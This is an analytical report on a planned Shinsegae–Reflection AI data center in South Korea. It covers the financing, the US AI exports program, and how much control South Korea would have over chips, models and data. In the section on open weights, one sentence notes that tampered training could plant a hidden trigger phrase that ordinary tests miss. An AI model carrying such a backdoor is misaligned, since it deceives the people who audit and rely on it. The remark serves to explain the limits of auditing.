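Naver can build a 200-megawatt AI data center with very little of its own cash upfront. On October 27, 2026, it turned its preliminary terms with Brookfield into a contract. Brookfield will set up a company, provisionally called Asset Co, and invest up to $9 billion (about 12 trillion won) through it in GPUs and data centers. According to Telecompaper's *Naver seals USD 9 bln Brookfield deal for AI factory expansion*, the money comes through Brookfield's AI infrastructure fund, and Asset Co will develop and manage the equipment. Naver's subsidiary Naver Cloud will buy the computing power as a service and resell it.

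The contract also met the main condition for Nvidia to invest $1 billion in Naver itself. 정 (2026) reported in *네이버, 브룩필드와 12조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯엔비디아도 곧 3대 주주로* that the investment would give Nvidia about 4.5 percent of Naver and make it the third-largest shareholder.

Naver Cloud's payments to Asset Co will depend on its revenue, so it will owe less if business is slow. Brookfield would normally bear the risk that customers don't come, so Naver guarantees the payments until as late as the end of 2034, for up to 18.74 trillion won, or 64.73 percent of its equity, as 김 (2026) reported in *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약*. Naver says the guarantee is meant to build trust and involves no actual spending. That is true as long as Naver Cloud can pay, but if it can't, Naver could lose more than the data center cost to build, because the guarantee is about one and a half times Brookfield's investment.

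Brookfield will own all of Asset Co, but Naver will have to include the company in its accounts as a subsidiary because Naver is considered to control it. Outside investors can therefore cover a company's initial costs, but the project may still appear on its books.

### What Shinsegae would have to put in

The table shows what Shinsegae would pay at three possible stakes in the joint venture if loans cover 70 percent of the cost and the owners supply the rest in proportion to their stakes. The last column covers only the building, power and cooling, assuming they cost a quarter of 14 trillion won and an outside investor owns the chips.

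| Shinsegae's stake | Site costs 10 trillion won | Site costs 14 trillion won | Site costs 19 trillion won | Building only, 3.5 trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 trillion | 0.84 trillion | 1.14 trillion | 0.21 trillion |
| 50% | 1.5 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 2.85 trillion | 0.53 trillion |
| 80% | 2.4 trillion | 3.36 trillion | 4.56 trillion | 0.84 trillion |

A half share in a 14-trillion-won site would cost Shinsegae about as much as the SSG.com and Hollywood deals combined. E-mart could probably borrow that over several years, though NICE would view the extra debt unfavorably. Reflection would have to find another 2.1 trillion won, a large sum for the company, so the venture would probably need a third investor. E-mart could cover part of Shinsegae's share with land instead of cash, as it did this year when its support for Shinsegae E&C included a store site worth 260 billion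 won.

Control could matter more than the size of the stake. If E-mart borrowed 2.1 trillion won for half of the venture and did not control it, its borrowings would rise from the 39 percent of assets that NICE estimates to about 42 percent. If it owned 51 percent and had to include all the venture's loans in its own accounts, the figure would be about 51 percent, just above the level at which NICE would consider a downgrade. As Naver's case shows, a guarantee and a leading role in the business might have the same effect even with a small stake.

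Copying Naver's deal at full size looks unrealistic. Scaled up to 250 megawatts, Naver's guarantee would be about 23 trillion won, roughly one and a half times E-mart's equity. For a 50-megawatt first phase, it would be 4.7 trillion won, or 30 percent of E-mart's equity. The equity needed for half of that phase, at a fifth of the cost in the table, would be only 420 billion won. E-mart could afford that, but the guarantee would still be a serious risk for a company with such thin profits.

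### The contracts lenders would want

Good customer contracts would reduce the need for a guarantee. If the joint venture borrowed 70 percent of 14 trillion won at 6 percent interest, and repaid the chip loans over five years and the building loans over fifteen, it would owe about 2 trillion won a year for the first five years. Lenders usually want income to exceed payments by a comfortable margin. With a 30 percent margin, the venture would need 2.6 trillion won a year after electricity, staff and other running costs.

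The most useful contracts would require customers to pay for reserved capacity whether they use it or not, and would last at least as long as the chip loans. Customers would also need finances strong enough to convince a lender that they will still be paying in year five. A large bank, a telecoms company or a Korean ministry would qualify. A hundred startups renting GPUs by the hour might bring in the same revenue in a good year, but they could all leave when a cheaper supplier appeared.

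E-mart itself could sign such a contract, but even by a generous estimate it needs less than 8 percent of the capacity. At the same price as other customers, it would provide only about 200 billion of the 2.6 trillion won. If it satisfied the bank by reserving much more capacity than it needs, it would in effect be guaranteeing the loan.

Reflection could also rent part of the site to train or run its models. A lender would want much firmer terms than Reflection has with SpaceX, in a deal that either side can cancel at short notice. Even with firmer terms, the lender would be relying on a company that needs to raise more money itself.

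## Why did Washington call the deal a win for its AI exports?

The US export bank can lend to foreign buyers of American goods, which could make the data center easier to finance, but by early December 2026 neither partner had announced any American public money for the project. Washington had mainly offered praise. It had reason to welcome the plan, which would bring American chips and models to an allied country just as the Trump administration was starting a program to export the two together. Korean newspapers called the deal that program's first project, although the program had not begun to take applications when the partners signed.

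### What officials said in March 2026

The Korea Times reported that Lutnick attended the opening of the "National AI Data Center" in San Francisco on March 16 before joining the signing at the same venue. The newspaper probably meant the National AI Center, a Commerce Department office and not a data center. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), a web page that uses the office's later name, describes it as the main national gateway for exporting American AI. On the same day as the signing, the department announced that companies would soon be able to propose packages of AI technology for the government to promote abroad, and the signing with a Korean chairman gave Lutnick a ready example.

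The Asia Business Daily quoted Lutnick as calling the partnership "a historic milestone for the Korean government, Korean businesses, and Korean customers." He also promised to support the project actively, but the Korean reports do not quote him saying how.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the deal on X as the news came out on March 16 and 17. He argued that the countries now building AI infrastructure would shape how the world governs AI. He said "America's job" was to ensure that allied countries build that infrastructure with the United States, according to an AFP report in The Star.

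Helberg wanted allies to build with America, but at the signing Chung was speaking to people who worry about relying on anyone. He hoped the plan would become a blueprint for South Korea and other countries that believe AI should develop independently, Digital Today reported.

The subheading of the Wall Street Journal's story on the deal described the U.S. administration as using AI chips and models as a tool for diplomacy.

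### How the export program works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. It directed the commerce secretary to set up the American AI Exports Program, which would promote "full-stack" packages to allies and partners, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). A full-stack package combines chips, data systems, models, security and applications. One of the order's aims, quoted by CyberScoop, is to get American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide.

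Officials began promoting the program before it had any rules. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, told Asia-Pacific ministers that "American AI is open for business" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). The government launched the program on October 21, and the Export-Import Bank of the United States announced its support the next day (EXIM, 2025).

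South Korea was an obvious early market. During Trump's state visit that same month, the two governments agreed on a technology deal that emphasized American AI exports, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* (2025). Five months before Shinsegae signed, the White House had already promoted Amazon's plan to invest $5 billion in South Korean cloud infrastructure through 2031 as a boost to American exports and AI leadership.

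By November 2026 the administration had replaced "AI" with "SI," for "Super Intelligence," in the names of the program and the export office, but the program is the same.

The detailed rules came in April 2026 in a formal notice, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium here is a team of companies that makes a joint offer. Each team had to cover five layers, and the Korean plan fits them fairly well:

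| Layer | Examples | Shinsegae and Reflection's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | Nvidia GPUs and a cloud service |
| Data | Data pipelines and labeling systems | Perhaps part of Reflection's "full-stack engineering" |
| Models | AI models and systems | Reflection's open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for the models and systems | Perhaps part of Reflection's "full-stack engineering" |
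| Applications | Software for an industry or a task | AI for E-mart's shops and logistics |

The notice also sets rules on who may supply each layer. An American company must lead the team and affirm that it has experience supplying products or services internationally. Foreign companies can join, but they need an exception from the government to supply the largest share of the hardware layer or provide the models. The government can grant that exception only for a package intended for the foreign company's home country. Shinsegae might need such an exception if it controlled the joint venture and the venture counted as the main supplier of the cloud service.

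American-made content should account for at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. A package built on Nvidia's GPUs could fall short, because Nvidia designs them in the United States but depends heavily on factories in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The Commerce Department treats the threshold as a presumption, so a package below it can still qualify.

The rules on models are stricter toward China. Normally, a company that is at least 51 percent American-owned must own the model, but an open-weight model qualifies if such a company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. An American team could therefore build a package around a French open-weight model. But Commerce will not accept an open-weight model whose developer is based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern," a legal category that includes China. Reflection and Shinsegae therefore could not offer Kimi or DeepSeek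 in an approved package, even if Beam were too weak.

Commerce planned two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium keeps a complete package ready for any suitable buyer and does not need to name a buyer when it applies. An "on-demand" consortium forms around a particular deal and needs to supply only the layers that deal requires.

Pre-set consortia could apply from April 1 to June 30, 2026. Commerce first checks that a proposal is complete, then reviews it with the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science and technology office. The commerce secretary makes the final decision on whether a package serves the national interest. Commerce uses no scoring formula and sets no limit on the number of winners. Under the notice, a proposal generally has a stronger case if it targets a market with proven demand where American engagement could sway a buyer choosing between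 American technology and that of a country of concern.

The government calls its approval "designation." A designated package joins what the American AI Exports Program's website calls a menu of vetted packages, which American officials present to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may also get:

- introductions to foreign officials and help in winning particular deals;
- priority when the government reviews its export license applications;
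- priority referrals to federal agencies that provide loans, guarantees or insurance.

None of this is certain. The notice states that designation does not guarantee a license, financing, any particular form of advocacy, or a buyer.

Shinsegae would probably benefit most from the referral for financing. An export bank helps foreign buyers pay for goods from its home country by lending to them or guaranteeing commercial banks' loans. EXIM would most naturally finance the GPUs, which could cost around $7 billion. But a referral only brings the request to the bank, which would apply its own lending standards and ask about customers and guarantees, as any other lender would. Diplomatic help could matter too, because the partners hope to sell to Korean ministries.

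### Was it the program's first project?

The Korea Times called the deal "the first partnership under the American AI Exports Program," and The Asia Business Daily called it the program's first case of technological cooperation. The headline on 최's article called it the US government's AI export number one. According to GMT8 Press (2026), the Wall Street Journal also described it as the first AI export project. Lutnick and Helberg do not make that claim in the remarks that these and other newspapers quoted.

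If "first project" means that the government had selected the deal under the program, the description was wrong, because Commerce had no procedure for designating projects in March 2026. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), a Commerce press release issued the day of the signing, said that companies could start submitting proposals on April 1, 16 days later, and that a future notice would give the full rules.

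Eight months later, on November 16, Commerce designated the first 33 packages. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The designations came nearly two months later than Commerce's target times implied for a proposal submitted on the last day.

Nineteen companies lead the 33 packages, some of them leading more than one. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the leaders. Salesforce also leads a package, which combines its cloud platform and data tools with AI agents that use its own and other companies' models, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

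IANS does not mention Reflection, but the company could still belong to a consortium led by another firm. It would have struggled to lead one in the spring, when it had not yet released a model and had little experience selling abroad. Even if Reflection belongs to one of the 33, that would not make the Korean data center a designated project, because a pre-set package is a general offer that need not involve a particular customer. IANS also notes that selection gives a consortium access to government support, not an export contract.

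The on-demand route suits the Korean project better because the project already has a buyer and a country. But Commerce didn't open that route until November 30, 2026. Even if the partners applied that day, they are very unlikely to have had a decision by early December.

The partners have not announced an American loan, guarantee or export license for the project either. Licensing may not be much of an obstacle. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It added these five countries because it saw an unusually high risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. South Korea is not among them. If exporters can already ship there without a license, priority in license processing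 would do little for this project.

Another deal from November is an example of more substantial American approval. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced an agreement with the Qatari government that allows exports of advanced American chips worth tens of billions of dollars. It describes a partnership between governments, and its summary does not mention the exports program. Shinsegae's deal is a memorandum between two companies, though an American minister appears in the photograph.

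In a looser sense, the newspapers may have been right. The program already existed in March, and this was probably the first deal anyone publicly presented as an example of it. Commerce can also support American companies outside the program, so Lutnick could keep his promise without designating anything. But a lender or Korean official would have been wrong to take "first project" to mean American approval or money.

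### American chips, open weights and China

The April notice lists reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" among the order's purposes. The reasoning is that switching suppliers is difficult. A company that buys thousands of Nvidia GPUs also trains its engineers to use them, writes software for them, and designs its power and cooling around Nvidia's racks. Changing to Chinese chips, such as Huawei's, would mean redoing much of that work, so a customer who starts with American hardware will probably buy more of it. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in an April announcement from the International Trade Administration that the program would help ensure the world built the next generation of AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values."

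Models are much easier to replace. Chinese open-weight models run well on Nvidia GPUs, and a customer can download a new one in an afternoon. If the United States sold only chips, it could win the hardware business while customers ran Chinese models on those chips. This helps explain why the program promotes whole packages and excludes Chinese models from them. The exclusion covers what the consortium offers, so a customer who rents GPUs could presumably still load a Chinese model on them.

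Reflection's open weights matter to this argument because many of the strongest American models are closed, so customers who want to keep their data on their own machines might choose a free Chinese model instead. An American open-weight model is also free and gives them the same control. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, presented Beam, Reflection's first open model, as another option for Western companies and governments that cannot or do not want to use Chinese models. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, also presented it as competition for China and reported that Reflection already had deals with several US government agencies.

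In March, however, this part of the argument depended on a model, Beam, that Reflection had not yet released. Beam has since proved faster than the leading Chinese open models but clearly less capable, which makes it less appealing to anyone who is free to use the Chinese models.

Selling American chips in South Korea also takes little promotion. Naver's AI factory will use Nvidia GPUs too, as would most of the other large sites if they follow the same pattern. Shinsegae's purchase would add to Nvidia's sales without displacing a Chinese supplier. The deal could have a greater effect on the choice of AI models, at least among Shinsegae's customers.

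Chinese companies could also benefit from American chips in an allied country by renting them over the internet. The November rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centers must check who their customers are and who owns those customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use to suggest products. Reflection and Shinsegae want mainly Korean customers, so they should lose little business because of the rule, but their cloud company would need staff to make the checks.

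Reema Bhattacharya, head of Asia research at the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft, told AFP that deals like this one help the United States strengthen its network of partners and reduce reliance on China. But she said most Asian governments do not want to choose between the two countries. She expects them to accept American partnerships on their own terms while making concessions to China to keep relations stable. If she is right, South Korea could welcome Shinsegae's data center without giving up Chinese technology elsewhere.

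### Would it have happened anyway?

In June 2026, before Commerce had selected anyone, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could approve deals the industry would pursue anyway. They argued that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft, using government support to change what other countries do.

The Shinsegae deal looks like a good example of their worry. Laskin approached Chung with a business proposal in December 2025, and Shinsegae had commercial reasons to accept. No account of the talks describes a Chinese bid that Washington helped to defeat, or an American official who brought the companies together. Chung did attend Vice President Vance's Christmas dinner around that time, but that is weak evidence that the government arranged the partnership. If the administration counts every such deal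 as a win, it will learn little about whether its policy works.

Commerce's rules offer a partial answer, because they favor proposals for markets where American engagement can change the buyer's decision. However, Commerce can designate a package for any foreign market if it judges this to be in the national interest. The 33 packages are about 42 percent of the 78 applications, and more may follow. Inclusion is worth less when so many packages are included, since the government cannot give all of them priority with the same Korean ministry at the same time.

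The government could also gain influence over how a deal works, even if the companies would have made it anyway. Applicants must describe their privacy and security measures, disclose certain suppliers and explain how they will comply with export controls. If a large Korean cloud is going to exist, Washington may reasonably prefer one it has reviewed. But the government gains this influence only if the companies apply, and officials praised the Shinsegae deal in March, before either partner could do so.

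American help might still be decisive, because the partners have to raise at least 14 trillion won, which is harder than signing a memorandum. A loan from EXIM for the GPUs could determine whether they build a full-size site, a small first phase or nothing. If it did, the program would have changed the outcome of a project it had no part in starting. The loan would also expose American taxpayers to some of the risk that customers never come.

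### Pax Silica and the Foundry School

The State Department has brought Shinsegae into a second initiative, Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to build supply chains for chips, AI, advanced manufacturing and energy around itself and friendly countries. South Korea, Japan, Australia, Singapore, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom take part, according to the Korean technology news site ZDNet Korea.

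Pax Silica covers much more than data centers. A GPU depends on a long chain of suppliers, including memory makers in South Korea and equipment makers in the Netherlands and Japan, so a shortage or an export ban anywhere along the chain can stop production. South Korea's place in the partnership owes far more to the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix than to Shinsegae. In June 2026 the United States announced new initiatives to expand the partnership (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In August the State Department announced a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials among allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

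Chung attended the launch of Pax Silica's Foundry School on September 3, 2026, at the Donald J. Trump Institute of Peace in Washington, at the invitation of Vance and the State Department. The State Department and Stanford University designed the school to train entrepreneurs, engineers and leaders for advanced manufacturing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the chief executives of the memory maker Micron and the chip equipment maker Applied Materials also attended. Vance told the audience that industrial security is national security, and Rubio described the school as a long-term project that needs universities, industry and government to work together.

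Helberg, who hosted the event, called Shinsegae's partnership with Reflection an important milestone in U.S.-South Korean cooperation on advanced industries, Lee reported. Helberg also described Chung as a strong partner in building trusted AI supply chains. Laskin, who spoke at the launch, presented the partnership as an example of how the United States and its allies work together.

This was warm praise for a project that had advanced little since March. Pax Silica and the exports program are also separate, though easily confused. ZDNet Korea described the exports program as the State Department's, but Commerce runs it. Helberg's praise at a State Department event is therefore little indication of whether Commerce will designate the project.

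Neither ZDNet Korea nor Lee mentioned a loan, a license or an order from the US government. Both relied on information from Shinsegae, which had good reason to report any new American support. Chung did meet Vance, Rubio and Helberg, and that access could help if the joint venture ever applies for American financing.

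## How much control would South Korea have over American chips and models?

South Korea could keep the building, the chips already installed and any model weights it had downloaded, even if its American suppliers withdrew. It would still need American companies for new chips, and Reflection or another developer for better models. A US court might also be able to order Reflection to hand over Korean customers' data. Laskin promised more control than this in Reflection AI's joint release with Shinsegae, describing infrastructure that South Korea can "control, audit and evolve on its own terms."

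He did not explain who would have this control. A retailer and an American startup would own the site. Nobody has announced a stake for the Korean state, so the government could influence the site only through its laws and, if ministries became customers, their contracts.

### Degrees of sovereignty

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for several aims. Many want to rely less on foreign platforms and to make sure AI systems follow local rules such as privacy law, according to AFP's report in The Star. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), however, argue in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that a country can fully escape dependence only by training its own model from scratch and running it on its own GPUs.

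The Shinsegae plan fails that test, as would almost any plan outside the United States and China. Bhattacharya of Verisk Maplecroft told AFP that most Asian countries cannot realistically become completely self-sufficient in the near term and are trying to become less vulnerable instead. A practical way to measure vulnerability is to ask what would happen to each part of the project if Reflection or the U.S. government stopped cooperating.

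| Layer | Who would control it | If the Americans stopped cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Location of data | The joint venture, under Korean law | Data would stay in South Korea |
| Building and power | Shinsegae or the joint venture | Little would change |
| Operation of the equipment | Reflection, alone or with Shinsegae | The site would need new operators quickly |
| Chips | Nvidia and the US government | Installed GPUs would keep working, but new ones might not arrive |
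| Published weights | Anyone with a copy | Customers could keep using them |
| New models | Reflection | Customers would have to improve the old ones or switch |
| Applicable law | South Korea, plus the US for Reflection | American orders would still bind Reflection |

### Who runs the machines

Storing data in South Korea makes it subject to Korean law. Police can search the building, regulators can inspect it, and the country's privacy law restricts sending personal information abroad. But an administrator in New York with the right password can copy a file from a Korean server in seconds, so South Korea's control over the data also depends heavily on who holds the administrator accounts and encryption keys.

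South Korea's control depends on who operates the equipment, which could be Reflection alone or both partners. Operators need wide access to install updates and diagnose slow systems. The joint venture could limit that access by employing Korean administrators, recording every remote session and letting customers hold their own encryption keys. Recent Nvidia GPUs can also process data that stays encrypted everywhere outside the chip, which makes it hard for even the operator to read.

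A majority of the shares would not by itself give Shinsegae control of operations. With 80 percent of the venture, it could probably outvote Reflection on prices and budgets, but it would still depend on Reflection's engineers if no one else knew how to run 800 racks. A contract could require Reflection to document the system, train Korean staff and let them take over if Reflection left. The partners have published no such terms.

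### What open weights allow

Laskin's case for open models, which Constantin quotes, is that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." This is largely right for customers who have the machines to run Beam. A hospital can copy the weights to computers with no internet connection, where nobody outside could read its questions or switch the model off. Beam's Apache 2.0 license has no end date, and Reflection can't revoke it for users who follow the terms, so Korean customers could keep Beam if Reflection went bankrupt or was bought by Nvidia.

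Open weights also make an audit easier. A Korean agency could test the model on millions of questions without Reflection seeing them. It could also study which internal signals accompany a particular answer, and confirm that the copy running in the data center is identical to the one it tested. With a closed model, the developer can change the version behind the service at any time.

But nobody can work out everything a model will do by reading 501 billion numbers. Someone who tampered with the training could make a model behave differently when its input contains a rare phrase, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. Elsewhere, the joint release promises South Korea "broad visibility" into the technology, which is more modest than "audit" and closer to what open weights provide.

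Korean developers could also adapt Beam with the training recipes Reflection published. According to Deutscher, these come with tools that measure how a change affects the model's abilities and safety guardrails. A company could train Beam on Korean legal documents, then check whether it had become more willing to help with dangerous requests, without needing Reflection's permission or help.

### What Reflection keeps

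Users don't get the full training data, so a Korean regulator can't check directly whether Reflection trained Beam on Korean citizens' personal information or on newspaper articles without permission. A developer also can't remove a bad source and retrain the model.

Reproducing Beam would be difficult even with the data. According to Marshall, its reinforcement learning used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which a model practices, in addition to the 10,500 GPUs. Reflection rented as many as 883,006 virtual processors at once to run the sandboxes and other experiments. A finished 250-megawatt site would have enough GPUs for a similar run, but a Korean team would have to build most of the practice tasks and surrounding software itself.

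Some developers do publish the rest. *K2-V2* (2025), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, distinguishes "fully open" models such as the team's own from open-weight ones. The team considered K2-V2 the strongest fully open model at the time and a rival to the leading open-weight models of its size. A country that cares most about audits might prefer such a model even if it scored lower than the best open-weight ones.

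Open weights also don't entitle anyone to the next version. Kan and colleagues describe a customer in 2028 whose security rules forbid sending data outside and who must use a model from 2027 because developers have stopped publishing good ones. They also note that licenses are becoming stricter. Reflection could publish its next model on worse terms or decide not to publish it.

This risk is manageable for Shinsegae's customers as long as another company publishes a good model, since Nvidia's GPUs can run almost any published model. Customers would have more trouble if the only good models were Chinese and their own rules or the joint venture's contracts forbade using them. They could reduce the risk by regularly testing a second model and avoiding software that works only with Reflection's.

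### American control over chips

Export controls are Washington's most powerful tool. American rules cover Nvidia's advanced GPUs even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, because the chips depend on American technology. The US government can require a license for a particular country, buyer or use, and then refuse to grant it. The rules still apply after delivery, so even with a Korean majority, the joint venture could not freely resell its GPUs abroad or pass them to a forbidden user.

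US export rules have favored South Korea. The Biden administration's January 2025 plan to limit chip exports to most of the world exempted South Korea and 17 other close partners, and the Trump administration withdrew the plan that May. The license requirement that the US introduced for five other countries in November 2026 doesn't apply to South Korea either, but it shows how quickly a country's position can change.

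A ban would stop the next delivery of GPUs but would not shut down those already in the building. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no remote off switch. Because the partners plan to build in phases, a ban after the first 50 megawatts could leave them with a large grid connection and too few chips to use it. Replacement parts could also run short, and after about five years the whole site would be out of date.

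If Reflection bought the GPUs in its own name and leased them to the venture, the venture could lose them in a dispute with Reflection. The venture would be safer if it owned the GPUs and had its own supply contract with Nvidia.

South Korea has no good substitute for American chips yet. Kan and colleagues judge that its two main AI chip startups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, are behind Nvidia and AMD in software, availability and the number of chips in use. Other Korean projects also rely on American chips. Park (2026) reports in *Dream factory* that SK Telecom, for example, plans a gigawatt-scale AI cloud built on Nvidia's technology. Shinsegae's site would add to this dependence.

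South Korea has some bargaining power because Nvidia needs memory from SK hynix and Samsung. A long cutoff of exports to South Korea would also hurt Nvidia, America's most valuable chip company, so a total ban is unlikely. It is easier to imagine the United States delaying shipments during a trade dispute or setting conditions on who may use the newest chips.

The US government can also block or delay models. Kan and colleagues report that it temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra. Open-weight models are less vulnerable to this, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. FutureSearch says the White House has also exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews. A later administration could end that exemption, though this would affect only models Reflection had not yet published.

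### American demands for data

The US government could also use the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid legal order, even if the data is in another country. Prosecutors generally need a warrant to get the contents of a message or file. Separately, intelligence agencies have used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each target.

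Reflection is an American company and would probably count as a cloud provider if it ran the Korean service. The joint venture would presumably be a Korean company, which is harder for an American court to reach. It would be difficult to decide whether Reflection "controls" the venture's data. Prosecutors would have a strong argument that it does if Reflection's engineers could copy any customer's files or its contract entitled it to them, but a weak one if Reflection owned a minority of the shares, supplied software and had no access to customer data.

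If an American prosecutor wanted the files of a Korean company that rents GPUs at the site, Reflection could receive an order in the United States to hand them over while Korean privacy law forbade it to send them. Reflection could ask the American judge to take Korean law into account, but the judge might still enforce the order. If the customer held the only encryption keys, Reflection could hand over only encrypted data, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require a company to be able to decrypt it.

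These powers apply to the company that holds the data. Nvidia does not gain access to a bank's files by selling it GPUs, and Beam does not send data back to Reflection when it runs on the bank's own machines. A ministry could use both and still avoid most of the American legal risk by choosing a Korean operator. The risk comes mainly from having Reflection run the cloud, and the partners could change the operator without replacing the chips or the model.

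### South Korea's own models

The South Korean government is paying for an alternative to foreign models. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. Kan and colleagues put the contest's total budget at about $350 million. Fifteen teams entered, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. The original target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

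The first evaluation, in January 2026, showed how strictly the government defines independence. NC AI dropped out after coming last, but the government disqualified Naver Cloud because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. Teams could copy a foreign model's design, but they had to train every part themselves from scratch. A version of Beam adapted to Korean would fail this test.

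Another startup, Motif Technologies, took the vacant place and lost it in August. Its Motif 3 model had scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). But that index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG added about 4 points to its lead in the total score. The rest came from other benchmarks (15 points), expert reviews (35) and user tests (25), according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026).

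When the science ministry announced the result, it praised Motif's technology but said the model had scored somewhat lower than the others for usability and applicability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Two weeks later, Kan and colleagues called the result baffling and the expert scoring opaque. Some suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis told the government that it had found no evidence of systematic memorization (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). Motif objected to its elimination, but in October only the other three teams were still competing.

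South Korea does not need an American partner to get a good open-weight model. All four teams in the second round published theirs, and Motif's was cheap to make. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for it cost about $15 million, including experiments, and that the company had fewer than 30 employees and 768 GPUs. They ranked it above the best American open-weight models of the time. (Its score of 47 can't be compared with Beam's 18 from November. No open-weight model scored above 46 in November, so the scale must have changed.)

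The contest's future is less certain. The government now expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). In March it plans to start a separate 4.7-trillion-won program for more powerful models. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both programs are worthwhile because he thinks companies and public agencies will probably choose the stronger model. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon says the programs serve different needs.

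Both efforts depend on Nvidia. Each remaining team is to get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the second half of 2026, and 3.9 trillion won of the new program is for 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The domestic program therefore gives South Korea control over models but leaves it dependent on Nvidia for chips.

Shinsegae's site could even support it. Ten thousand GPUs are about a sixth of what a full 250-megawatt site might hold. The venture could also run LG's or Upstage's models for customers who wanted them. The government values six months' rental of 1,000 GPUs at about 40 billion won, or roughly 9,100 won per GPU per hour. Shinsegae's venture would recover its investment at about half that rate, 4,500 won, if it rented out every GPU. But neither partner has announced an agreement with a Korean model developer.

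### What the Korean government has said

In their joint release, the partners claim the Korean government's support but quote no Korean official. The Korea Times and BizHanKook covered the American government's role in the signing but quoted no Korean official either. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok met Chung and Laskin eight days later, which shows high-level interest but not a commitment.

The Asia Business Daily's own assessment was that Reflection's open-weight approach fits the government's policy on sovereign AI. The government's AI action plan for 2026–2028, completed in February 2026, lists AI models and computing infrastructure among its twelve priorities, but almost any large AI data center would fit such broad goals.

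The government has been much more explicit about other projects. GS's site, where President Lee attended the groundbreaking, is part of the government's program of national projects, according to Telecompaper's *GS begins construction of 1.2 GW AI data centre in South Korea*. According to Kan and colleagues, SK, GS and Naver account for all 18.4 gigawatts of the national data center plan, leaving none for Shinsegae.

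The government also plans to serve the customers Shinsegae wants. In July, Bae said the government would develop a security-focused AI model for the public sector (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). A ministry that can get a state-backed Korean model would need a good reason to choose Beam.

### More autonomy or more dependence?

Supporters of the plan can point out that if the partnership failed, South Korea would still have a powered building full of GPUs, published models that nobody could take back and, with luck, staff who knew how to run them. A company that rents a closed American model over the internet has no such fallback if the developer or the US government withdraws access. The site would make South Korea more independent than renting would, even with American chips.

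Critics can make an equally serious case that ministries and banks might build their systems around an American-run cloud, with American models on American chips, and then find it expensive to leave. Their fees would help pay for Reflection's next model instead of LG's or Upstage's. Washington's export program aims to create this kind of lasting reliance on American technology. Calling the project "sovereign" could make the problem worse by leading officials to think they had already solved it.

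The Korean site would give South Korea more control if customers would otherwise send their data to servers in the United States, but less if they would otherwise choose Naver's cloud and a Korean model. The partners could strengthen their case by giving Korean staff the administrator accounts, letting the venture own its GPUs, and guaranteeing that customers can use any model and keep their own encryption keys. Public agencies can demand these terms before signing a contract.

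## Where would it stand, how would it get power, and how far has it got?

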